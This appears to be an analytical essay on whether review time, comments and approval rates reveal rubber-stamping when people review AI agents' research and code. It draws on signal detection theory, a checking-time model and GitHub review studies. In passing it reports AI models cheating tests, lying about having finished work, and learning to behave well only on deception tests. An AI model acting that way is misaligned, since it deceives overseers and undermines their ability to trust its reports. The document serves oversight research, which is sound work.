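# Review Time, Comments and Approval Rates as Signs of Rubber-Stamping, and How Reviewers Game Them

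## What a review records, and why research claims are hard to check

Much of science and engineering depends on people who approve other people's work. Journal referees recommend papers, patent examiners allow applications, and engineers sign off on colleagues' code. Each approval leaves a record of timestamps, comments and verdicts, known as review telemetry. Managers and auditors sometimes use these records to judge whether a reviewer really examined the work. They worry about rubber-stamping, which means approving work without the scrutiny that others take the approval to represent. When the work is research and nobody will soon learn whether it was right, these records may be the only evidence they have.

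In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI company reviews forty experiment reports in a day. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, ran the experiments and wrote the reports. Each report ends in a research claim, a conclusion drawn from experiments, data or argument that someone has to accept or reject. One of the claims is "this training method reduces deception". The researcher's manager works in another specialty and cannot judge the reports, so she opens the review log. An eight-hour day would allow twelve minutes per report, but she finds that a typical report was open for four minutes. The researcher wrote nine comments in total, two of them questions, and approved all forty reports.

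She has grounds for suspicion, but either a careful or a careless review could have produced this log. The researcher may have designed the experiments himself, recognized thirty of the reports as reruns of a setup he knew well, and gone straight to the two numbers that could have gone wrong. He may instead have scrolled to the approval button without reading the reports.

### The four signals in the log

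Review time is the time a reviewer spends actively examining an item. Few systems record it. They usually record latency, the time from submission to verdict, which includes the hours an item sat in the queue. A report submitted at 9 a.m. and approved at 4 p.m. has a latency of seven hours, but its review time may be forty seconds. The time a report stays open on the screen is a closer estimate, but it includes breaks and omits work done elsewhere, such as reading a printout or discussing the design the week before.

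Comment density is the number of comments per item, or per page or line reviewed. The choice of denominator matters. If AI agents start to write reports twice as long and the reviewer leaves the same number of comments on each, density per report stays the same while density per page halves. A note about a typo in a legend also counts as much as a note that the control group had seen the training data. A reviewer who reruns an analysis, gets the same answer and approves it without comment adds nothing to the count.

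Questions are a kind of comment, but they should be counted separately because a good question is hard to write without following the argument up to the gap it asks about. The count misses questions asked in chat or in person. It also includes questions that fit any report, such as "would this hold with a larger sample?", which reviewers can use for review theater, the production of visible signs of scrutiny without the scrutiny.

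The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that a reviewer approves, here forty out of forty. It doesn't measure how good the forty reports were. The manager would like to know the reviewer's responsiveness to quality, which is his approval rate for sound work minus his approval rate for flawed work. Someone who approves 95% of sound reports and 40% of flawed ones has a responsiveness of 55 percentage points, and someone who approves everything has a responsiveness of zero. To calculate it, she must know which reports were flawed. That requires ground truth, an independent and reliable answer to whether each claim is correct, and she would have little need for the log if she had it.

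Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, recommend that auditors of AI companies track how often people review the output of AI agents, how quickly, and with how many comments. They would add evidence from the transcripts of people's sessions with the agents, such as how long a person spent inspecting what an agent produced and whether the person probed it or just asked for another try, though most of these transcript measures are still untried. Auditors would use a fall in any of the measures to decide where to look harder. But the authors warn that steady numbers are no evidence of good comprehension and that changed numbers do not prove bad comprehension, and they know of no clear threshold below which understanding has failed.

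### Missing scrutiny and wrong verdicts

Whether approved work turns out to be true does not establish whether the reviewer rubber-stamped it. If nine reports in ten are sound, a reviewer who approves them all unread will be right nine times in ten. A referee who works through every derivation in a paper will still be wrong if the data were invented.

Under the definition used here, whether an approval is a rubber stamp also depends on what other people take it to mean. Suppose the researcher's team takes a click on "approve" to mean only that the run finished and that the numbers in the text match the numbers in the output. Then four minutes may be enough, and forty approvals in a day are honest work. If the team next door takes the same click to mean "a competent person has checked that the conclusion follows", the approvals are rubber stamps for that team's purposes, even though the researcher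 has done everything his own team expects. The manager therefore has to find out what an approval is supposed to certify before she interprets the timestamps, and organisations are often vague about this.

### Why a false claim can go unnoticed

When code fails a test or a customer complains, an engineer can trace the fault to a particular change and check the log to see who approved it. This evidence is late and incomplete (a security hole can go unnoticed for years), but there is enough of it for a manager to compare a reviewer's approvals with what later broke.

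Suppose the claim "this training method reduces deception" is false, and the method has only taught the model to recognise tests for deception and behave well on them. Nothing crashes, the scores improve, and the next team builds on the result. Any harm appears much later and somewhere else, and people may never connect it with the report.

Such claims are already being made. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies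 are included. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the finding applies to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic withheld most of what METR had found most informative. A conscientious reviewer could spend a week on the claim "AI has doubled the pace" and still be unsure, and nothing that happened in the following month would settle it.

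AI models can do part of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score. Such reruns are useful because they rule out one class of error. But a successful rerun shows only that the code produces the table, and the reviewer who clicks "approve" still has to judge whether the table supports a claim about deception.

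### The argument from the UK AI Security Institute

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why that remaining part is so hard. Their subject is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. They call fuzzy tasks "hard-to-supervise" when human judgement of them is also systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment implies is often one of these tasks.

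Their evidence for the flawed judgement comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, corrects itself less well. Alignment research is in a worse position than either, on their account, because the decisive test would be to deploy a powerful system and see whether it misbehaves, and by then the mistake may be catastrophic. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about whether a powerful system would misbehave.

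Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent's early reports contain mislabelled axes, which reviewers notice and reject, and unrepresentative test sets, which they mostly miss. Training penalises the mislabelled axes, so after enough rounds the agent labels its axes correctly but still uses unrepresentative test sets.

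If this is right, a diligent reviewer will come to look, in the manager's log, like a colleague who has stopped reading. He comments on the faults he can see, and as those disappear he has less to write and fewer reasons to refuse. His comment density falls, his approval rate rises and his reviews get shorter, even though he is as diligent as before. Neither reviewer would have found the flaws that remain.

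Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect reviews to miss problems. AI agents make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that a reviewer would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce a lot of work quickly, which increases the total number of errors and the pressure on reviewers to hurry. Separate reports may also share a hidden assumption. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are weaker evidence than they appear if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, but a log would show ten approvals whether or not they do.

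The paper supports this claim by argument and does not compare how many errors remain in AI-made and human-made research after review. The figures it cites are narrower. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models submit misleading work, but they come from tasks where someone could detect it, and the authors grant that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. To test the larger claim, they suggest giving agents and reviewers problems whose answers are already known but too recent for the models to have learned, or having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of papers while another team looks for them.

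Carlsmith takes a more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), which sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts, and humanity has a good record of answering these questions. The record is poor only in conceptual research, where there is little to do except think. Much alignment research is experimental and looks to him like normal science, so he expects people to evaluate it tolerably well, though less easily than work judged by a metric.

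The two positions are closer than they look, because a single report can contain all the kinds of work Carlsmith describes. A reviewer can confirm that the deception score fell from 30% to 12% by reading a number, and twelve minutes is enough time for that but very little else. Whether the training caused the fall is a question of normal science, and a competent reviewer could make progress on it in an afternoon. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument about the step from "scores lower on this test" to "deceives less", since nobody can look up the answer.

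### How much there is to review

The forty reports are invented, but the pressure behind them is real. The most quoted figure on it is that Claude now "leads" 26% of the AI research and development at Anthropic. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the figure was for August, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and no part that Anthropic measured ran without people. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

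Under the definition of "leads", taken from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that the human doesn't have to understand what the AI has done. A person who approved every output without reading it would satisfy the last part of the definition.

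The 26% figure is itself a research claim that is hard to check. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. The figure covers all kinds of development work, including code, so it is not a count of research conclusions awaiting approval. It is decent evidence of a steep rise, but weaker evidence for the exact share.

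Human attention has not grown nearly as fast. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. The company's safety monitoring illustrates the gap, although it screens agents' behaviour and does not judge their findings. IT之家 reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and pass the fifty or so with the highest priority to a person, or about one in two thousand of those flagged.

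## What approval rates and review times can show in principle

If the manager knew which of the forty reports were sound and which were flawed, she could use signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Researchers who study hearing use it to separate how well a listener detects a faint tone from how ready the listener is to say "I heard it". The theory applies to any task where someone sorts two kinds of thing on uncertain evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection as examples. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

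In review, the signal is a flaw. The manager needs two proportions:

hit rate H = flawed claims rejected ÷ all flawed claims

false-alarm rate F = sound claims rejected ÷ all sound claims

Responsiveness to quality is then H − F. Some papers use the labels the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people respond to an AI adviser, a hit is the acceptance of correct advice, so a person who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate instead of the zero they would have under the definitions used here. It counts only cases in which the person's own answer differed from the AI's, which makes sense because accepting advice one already agreed with is weak evidence of having weighed it. Review logs rarely include the reviewer's own prior answer, so a manager usually can't apply the same filter.

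In the theory, every claim gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed claims look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound claims come with poor explanations and some flawed ones with excellent charts. The reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than some threshold. One number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how far apart flawed and sound claims look to this reviewer, in standard deviations. Another gives the position of the threshold. The formulas are:

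d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.03) is about −1.9. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell flawed claims from sound ones. A threshold of 0 lies midway between the two groups, and a reviewer with a higher threshold leans towards approval.

### Two reviewers who both approve 90%

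Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are flawed. Reviewer A approves 97% of the sound claims (873) and 27% of the flawed ones (27), for a total of 900 approvals. Reviewer B approves 90% of the sound claims (810) and 90% of the flawed ones (90), also for a total of 900.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 73% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 10% |
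| Responsiveness to quality | 70 points | 0 points |
| d′ | about 2.5 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| Flawed share of approved claims | 3% | 10% |

The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish A from B. Three percent of the claims A approves are flawed. The claims B approves are no less likely to be flawed than unreviewed claims, and B may be rejecting a tenth of claims at random, which is an easy way to fake a respectable approval rate.

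If the manager knows what share of the work is flawed, the approval rate can still set an upper limit on the share of flaws a reviewer caught. A reviewer who rejects 2% of claims when 10% are flawed has caught at most a fifth of the flaws, even if every rejection was right. For A and B the limit is 100%, so it doesn't help.

The researcher approved all forty reports he reviewed. If 10% of such reports are flawed, the chance that all forty are sound is about 1.5%, so he almost certainly approved at least one flawed report. If 1% are flawed, the chance is 67%, and a perfect reviewer would usually have the same record. A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the incoming work is flawed. Even then, his approval rate shows only that he missed something, which a careful reviewer can also do.

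Approval rates can also change while the ability to spot flaws stays about the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Half the recommendations were correct, and half broke exactly one of the user's requirements, always with a customer review on display that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only how the evidence was labelled and how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. When the customer reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, the models caught 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations, whatever the account. But they rejected 39% of the correct ones when there was no account and 60% when the account was detailed. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct recommendations from bad ones, rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, while their approval rate fell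 from about 31% to 20%.

A manager who saw only that fall might have concluded that the models had become better at finding errors, when they had actually become more suspicious of correct work. The experiment is a clean example of a change in threshold alone, although the errors were easy to find, the reviewers were not people, and two of the five models barely changed.

The right threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the stricter threshold that came with the detailed accounts is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a claim about the safety of a powerful system, but it probably isn't for a routine rerun. Two equally able and careful reviewers can therefore have quite different approval rates because they review different kinds of work.

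Responsiveness also depends on the threshold. If A kept the same d′ but demanded much stronger evidence before rejecting anything, with a threshold of 1.5, A's hit rate would fall to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 0.3%. Responsiveness would drop from 70 points to 40, although A could still tell good work from bad equally well. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore count H − F among the measures that mix ability with bias. H − F is still useful because it is easy to read and because a value of zero always means a d′ of zero.

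The formula for d′ separates a reviewer's ability from their threshold only if the impressions made by flawed and sound claims both follow bell curves of the same width. Approvals and rejections alone aren't enough to test that assumption, but ratings from 1 to 6 on the review form could be.

The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which is common in review logs. For the researcher who approved everything, H and F are both 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. Most psychologists then treat d′ as 0 by convention. A common repair adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one to the total in each group. If four of his forty reports were flawed, the repair gives him a hit rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a d′ of about 0.9. He rejected nothing, so his d′ is above 0 only because the flawed group is smaller than the sound one. When there are few flaws and few rejections,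 the raw counts are safer to use than any formula.

### When the answer key is a second opinion

The manager has no answer key for research claims, but can ask a second expert to read the same reports and treat whatever that expert calls flawed as flawed. Suppose the second expert correctly judges 70% of sound claims and 70% of flawed ones, which may be an overestimate where experts disagree about what an experiment implies.

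The second reader calls 70 of the 100 flawed claims flawed, but also 270 of the 900 sound claims. As a result, only 21% of the 340 claims in the "flawed" pile are actually flawed, and 4.5% of the 660 claims in the "sound" pile are flawed too. If the second reader's mistakes are unrelated to A's, A approves about 83% of the "flawed" pile and 94% of the "sound" pile, which is a gap of 11 points instead of A's true gap of 70.

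In general, the gap shrinks to:

apparent gap = true gap × (flawed share of the "flawed" pile − flawed share of the "sound" pile)

Here the multiplier is 0.206 − 0.045, or about 0.16. B's gap is still zero, so A still looks better on average, but chance can now easily hide the difference. Over forty reports, the standard error of A's apparent gap (how much it typically varies by chance) is about 11 points, as large as the gap itself.

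If the manager knew which claims were flawed, she could tell the two reviewers apart after about five flawed claims, or roughly fifty reviews at a flaw rate of 10%. A rejects at least three out of five flawed claims 87% of the time, and B does so less than 1% of the time.

With the 70% second reader, she needs about 270 reviews to have an 80% chance of showing that A does better than someone who approves the same share at random, at the usual 5% risk of a false finding. Comparing A directly with B takes about 570 reviews from each, because both gaps are then uncertain. At forty reports a day, 270 reviews take about seven working days, but a journal referee who handles ten papers a year would need 27 years. The second reader also has to read every report.

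The number rises steeply when flaws are rare, as these rough calculations for reviewer A show:

| Second reader is right | Claims that are flawed | A's apparent gap | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10% | 34 points | about 55 |
| 90% of the time | 1% | 6 points | about 1,100 |
| 70% of the time | 10% | 11 points | about 270 |
| 70% of the time | 1% | 1 point | about 8,000 |

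A and B are harder to tell apart when flaws are rare, because they would behave differently less often and the second reader's false alarms would far outnumber the real catches. At a flaw rate of 1%, only 7 of the 304 claims that the 70% reader calls flawed really are. Improving the second reader helps a great deal, which suggests spending the money on fewer and much more thorough second readings.

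The manager could undo the shrinkage by dividing the 11 points by 0.16, which gives back the true 70. But the margin of error grows by the same factor, so she needs as many reviews as before. She must also know that the second reader is right 70% of the time, which she can learn only from claims whose answers are already known.

All of this assumes that the reviewer and the second reader make unrelated mistakes. If they share blind spots, the result is biased, and more data will only make the manager more confident of the wrong number. Suppose B and the second reader both judge reports only by the writing, and writing quality has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. B rejects the worst-written 10% of reports, and the second reader calls the worst-written 20% flawed. B then approves half of the reports called flawed and all of the reports called sound, so B appears to have a gap of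 50 points but can't tell true claims from false ones.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes a similar hazard in comparing error rates in work done with and without AI. An audit that misses the same share of errors in both only makes a real difference look smaller, but one that catches some kinds of error better than others can create a false difference. Shared blind spots are likely if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training removes the errors that reviewers notice. A second reviewer with the same background will then tend to pass the same flaws, and the two reviewers' agreement will look like careful review in the log.

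### How long an ideal reviewer would check

Review time seems a more direct sign of scrutiny than the approval rate, because examining a report takes time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little time and badly designed interfaces among the things that stop people noticing signs of trouble. But more time is not always better, so the useful comparison for a manager is with the time a good reviewer would spend.

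Lijo, an independent researcher, offers a model of this in a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves. A draft contains an error with probability q. The reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of having found it by then is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A found error costs R minutes to repair. A missed one costs c minutes later on, often of somebody else's time. The ideal reviewer makes the expected total as small as possible:

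V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × c]

Each extra minute of checking buys less than the one before, because an error that was there would probably have turned up already. The ideal reviewer stops when one more minute of checking saves exactly one expected minute later. That happens at:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The quantity q† is the error rate at or below which checking isn't worth the time, so there V* is zero.

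In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the ideal check lasts about 12 minutes. If AI agents improve until only 1% do, it lasts about 50 seconds. A manager who saw review times fall this much would wrongly suspect rubber-stamping.

As long as the reviewer keeps checking, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. At an error rate of 10%, a twelve-minute check misses about 8.5% of the errors, so 0.85% of all drafts go out wrong. At 1%, the fifty-second check misses about 85% of the errors, which again leaves 0.85% of drafts wrong. Better drafts save the reviewer time but don't make the final work more reliable until the error rate drops below q† and the reviewer stops checking. Lijo credits the mathematics to the theory of search that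 Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s, and claims only that its application to AI is new.

As the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the ideal reviewer's hit rate falls from about 92% to 15%. Because the model contains no false alarms, responsiveness falls by as much, and the approval rate rises from about 91% to 99.8%. So a reviewer who is behaving sensibly can show all the signs of one who has given up. Even in a test using drafts with known flaws, this reviewer would miss most of them, and nobody could tell whether that was negligence without knowing how often real drafts are wrong.

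The conclusion rests on simplifying assumptions, which Lijo sets out:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the exponential curve above.
- A repaired draft is sound.
- The reviewer knows the error rate and the costs, and minimises the expected total.
- The reviewer decides on a checking time in advance and doesn't stop at the first error.

If the reviewer stops at the first error, the escaped share falls slightly as the error rate rises, from 0.84% of drafts at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%. But if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer holds.

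The inputs matter at least as much. If a missed error wastes a thousand hours instead of ten, a modest figure for a false safety claim that several teams build on, the ideal check becomes 35 minutes at a 10% error rate and 24 minutes at 1%. Review time still falls as the drafts improve, but it never gets near fifty seconds. The researcher's four minutes per report would be ideal under the original assumptions if about 1.9% of reports contained an error, but far too short if a missed error wasted a thousand hours.

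Errors that are hard to find have the opposite effect. If finding one takes an hour on average and missing one still wastes ten hours, q† rises to about 10.2%. An ideal reviewer who faced an error rate of 10% would then not check at all, and every error would go through. Skipping the check saves time in that case, but anyone who took the approval as evidence of scrutiny would be misled. It is better to make errors easier to find, for instance by having agents attach the raw data and the code behind each figure. In the model, this lowers the share of errors that go through, whereas more accurate drafts alone don't lower that share as long as checking is still worthwhile.

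### Trusting the author too much

The ideal reviewer in the model knows the error rate. Suppose instead that the reviewer believes 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10%. The reviewer still spends fifty seconds on each draft, but about 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error. The log looks the same as it would for a reviewer who is right about the 1%, at least until someone finds the errors.

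Lijo compares reviewers who misjudge the error rate with one who knows it. A reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner but is about 33 minutes worse off overall once the missed errors are counted. One who overestimates it tenfold is only about 7 minutes worse off. Whatever the detection curve, trusting the author too much can never lengthen the review or reduce the number of missed errors. A manager who rewards speed will therefore tend to favour the reviewers who trust the drafts most.

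Lijo tested this prediction on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed briefs drafted by another model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could check a figure by looking up the filing. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

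When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more on average as the rate rose, but in nearly every review it checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every figure in every review. The model's smooth curve fits the average fairly well but fits individual reviews badly. An average review time could mislead in the same way, since a mean of four minutes may combine a few thorough reviews with many in which the reviewer checked nothing.

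Lijo then used drafts of which 30% contained an error and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews the reviewer looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the stated time values, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but later added 135 minutes. Adding a warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews the model remarked that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

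The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so none of the missed errors came from careless reading. The number of lookups was an excellent sign of this reviewer's scrutiny because nine lookups covered everything that could be wrong. A report that concludes "this training method reduces deception" has no list of lines that would cover every possible error.

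The experiment is good evidence that one AI model behaves this way when its instructions spell out the costs. It isn't direct evidence about people, and it didn't confirm that the share of escaped errors stays constant, because the full check caught every planted error. The closest human evidence in Lijo's paper is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also received an overview of how to use it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. These results fit over-trust, but Lijo points out that people who knew the error rate and had little at stake might have behaved similarly.

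### When the reviewer never learns the error rate

For claims that take years to verify, the reviewer has a belief about the error rate and hardly anything to correct it with.

In Lijo's model, the error rate has to come from audited drafts. Checking can stop once an audit shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at or below 0.85%, which requires auditing 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. That is feasible for figures copied from company filings. It is not feasible when the auditor is the second reader who is right 70% of the time, because that reader would object to about a hundred of the 352 drafts even if all of them were sound.

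People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity reliably makes people more inclined to answer "nothing there", but has no consistent effect on d′, a measure of how well they distinguish targets from non-targets. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. According to a leading account of the effect, people also have a quitting threshold, a length of time after which they give up on an image.

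Evidence on visual search suggests that a lack of feedback, if anything, makes reviewers less likely to drift towards approving everything. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "nothing there" answers when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because people learn how rare targets are from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people respond to rarity by widening the category and flagging items they would earlier have let pass, so a reviewer without feedback could become fussier over time.

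This evidence has two limits. The smaller studies in the meta-analysis report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Judging an argument also differs from looking for a knife in an X-ray image. The screener knows what a knife looks like and lacks only a sense of how common knives are. But a reviewer who never learns which claims were false may also fail to learn what a false claim looks like, which would lower d′ too.

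The research suggests that expectations about the error rate strongly influence reviewers, and that reviewers without data on outcomes will base those expectations on something else. They may go by the agent's reputation, its record on tasks with clear answers, or a number in a company announcement. Reputation and past record can be accurate for errors like mislabelled axes but far too optimistic for conclusions about deception.

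A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate can still use the model. Expected cost rises in proportion to the error rate, so the reviewer should check as if the average of the plausible rates were true. A reviewer who thinks 1% and 10% equally likely should assume 5.5%, which in Lijo's example means spending just over nine minutes per draft. That is much closer to the twelve minutes for a 10% rate than to the fifty seconds for a 1% rate. Reviews of under a minute make sense only if the reviewer is nearly certain that errors are rare. A manager who finds such reviews in the log can ask what error rate the reviewer assumes and which audited reports it came from.

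## Logs of people reviewing AI-written code

Code review comes first because it has the fullest public record of people approving AI work. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, people propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests for others to review. The site keeps every verdict, comment and timestamp, and anyone can download them for open-source projects. AI agents now submit many pull requests. The AI companies don't publish similar records of how their staff review research reports.

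Code is also an easier case than reports about deception, because engineers can often trace a fault to the change that caused it. If logs can't show whether a code reviewer was careless or justifiably trusting, they probably won't show it for someone reviewing forty reports about deception.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked in *Habituation at the Gate* whether people become more lenient towards AI agents' code as they review more of it. They used a public dataset of pull requests that agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They kept the 400 people who had each written at least ten reviews of these pull requests (11,429 reviews in total) and split each person's reviews into an early and a late half.

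The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into tenths by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. Between the first tenth and the last, requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The comments hardly got shorter, at 17 or 18 words each.

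One person can review the same pull request several times, and each review counts as an approval, a request for changes or a comment without a verdict. A 30% approval rate here therefore doesn't mean that reviewers turned down 70% of the pull requests. Someone who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, even though they approved the only pull request they reviewed. The rate can rise because reviewers approve more pull requests or because they need fewer rounds to reach the same decision.

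The paper's main figure is larger, a rise of 14.5 points from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Its description of the tenths can be read two ways. Yu and colleagues may have divided each person's reviews into ten, so that everyone contributes to every tenth. Or they may have pooled all the reviews and sorted them by where each fell in its reviewer's sequence, such as first, twentieth or hundredth, so that only busy reviewers could appear in the last tenths. With pooling, the last four tenths would come entirely from the busier half of the 400 reviewers, because the median reviewer wrote 17 reviews. Part of the rise would then be a difference between busy and occasional reviewers.

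The headline figure is still probably close. A steady rise that produced a 6.7-point difference between the first and second halves would produce a difference of about 12 points between the first tenth and the last, and chance could account for the other two or three points. The safest figure is the average of each person's own change, 6.1 points, because it gives occasional and busy reviewers equal weight.

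### Habituation and the other explanations

Yu and colleagues think the pattern best fits habituation, in which people who have approved a long run of harmless changes stop looking closely. But the agents' code may have improved, the reviewers may have had good reason to trust it more, or they may have had too much to do.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects, to check whether reviewers had become more lenient overall. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' work and 37.8% of people's. By June, they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's, partly because the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%. That drop counts against general leniency and against the simplest workload explanation, since a reviewer who rushes everything should approve people's changes more readily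 too.

The comparison can't separate habituation from better code, because both would raise approval rates only for agents' code. It also uses monthly averages, since too few individuals had enough reviews for a before-and-after test. The code written by people may also have changed, for instance if they gave easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones.

All four agents in the main analysis received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they acknowledge as a crucial gap. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later changes were simply easier, but size doesn't measure whether a change is correct.

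The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approval should rise with the date if the agents' makers had improved the code for everyone, and with the number of reviews each person had done if reviewers were getting used to agents. They fitted a model with both factors to each reviewer's record and found that experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers, while the date had one for 46%.

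For any one person, however, the two rise together, because the fifteenth review always comes after the fifth. A typical person has only 17 reviews, so a model can hardly separate the two. Practice can also improve the code itself, because the reviewer may be the person who gave the agent its task, and by the fifteenth attempt may have learned which tasks suit the agent and how to describe them.

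The model works only for people whose verdicts vary, so the analysis excluded 52 people who had never approved anything and five who had approved everything. The researcher with forty approvals out of forty would also have been excluded.

Yu and colleagues base their main argument for habituation over justified trust on reviewers' comments. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect as closely as before. In the logs, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most, with a correlation of −0.556, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

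Less checking and fewer comments are doubtful signs of rubber-stamping. In Lijo's model, an ideal reviewer who has good reason to trust the author also checks less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

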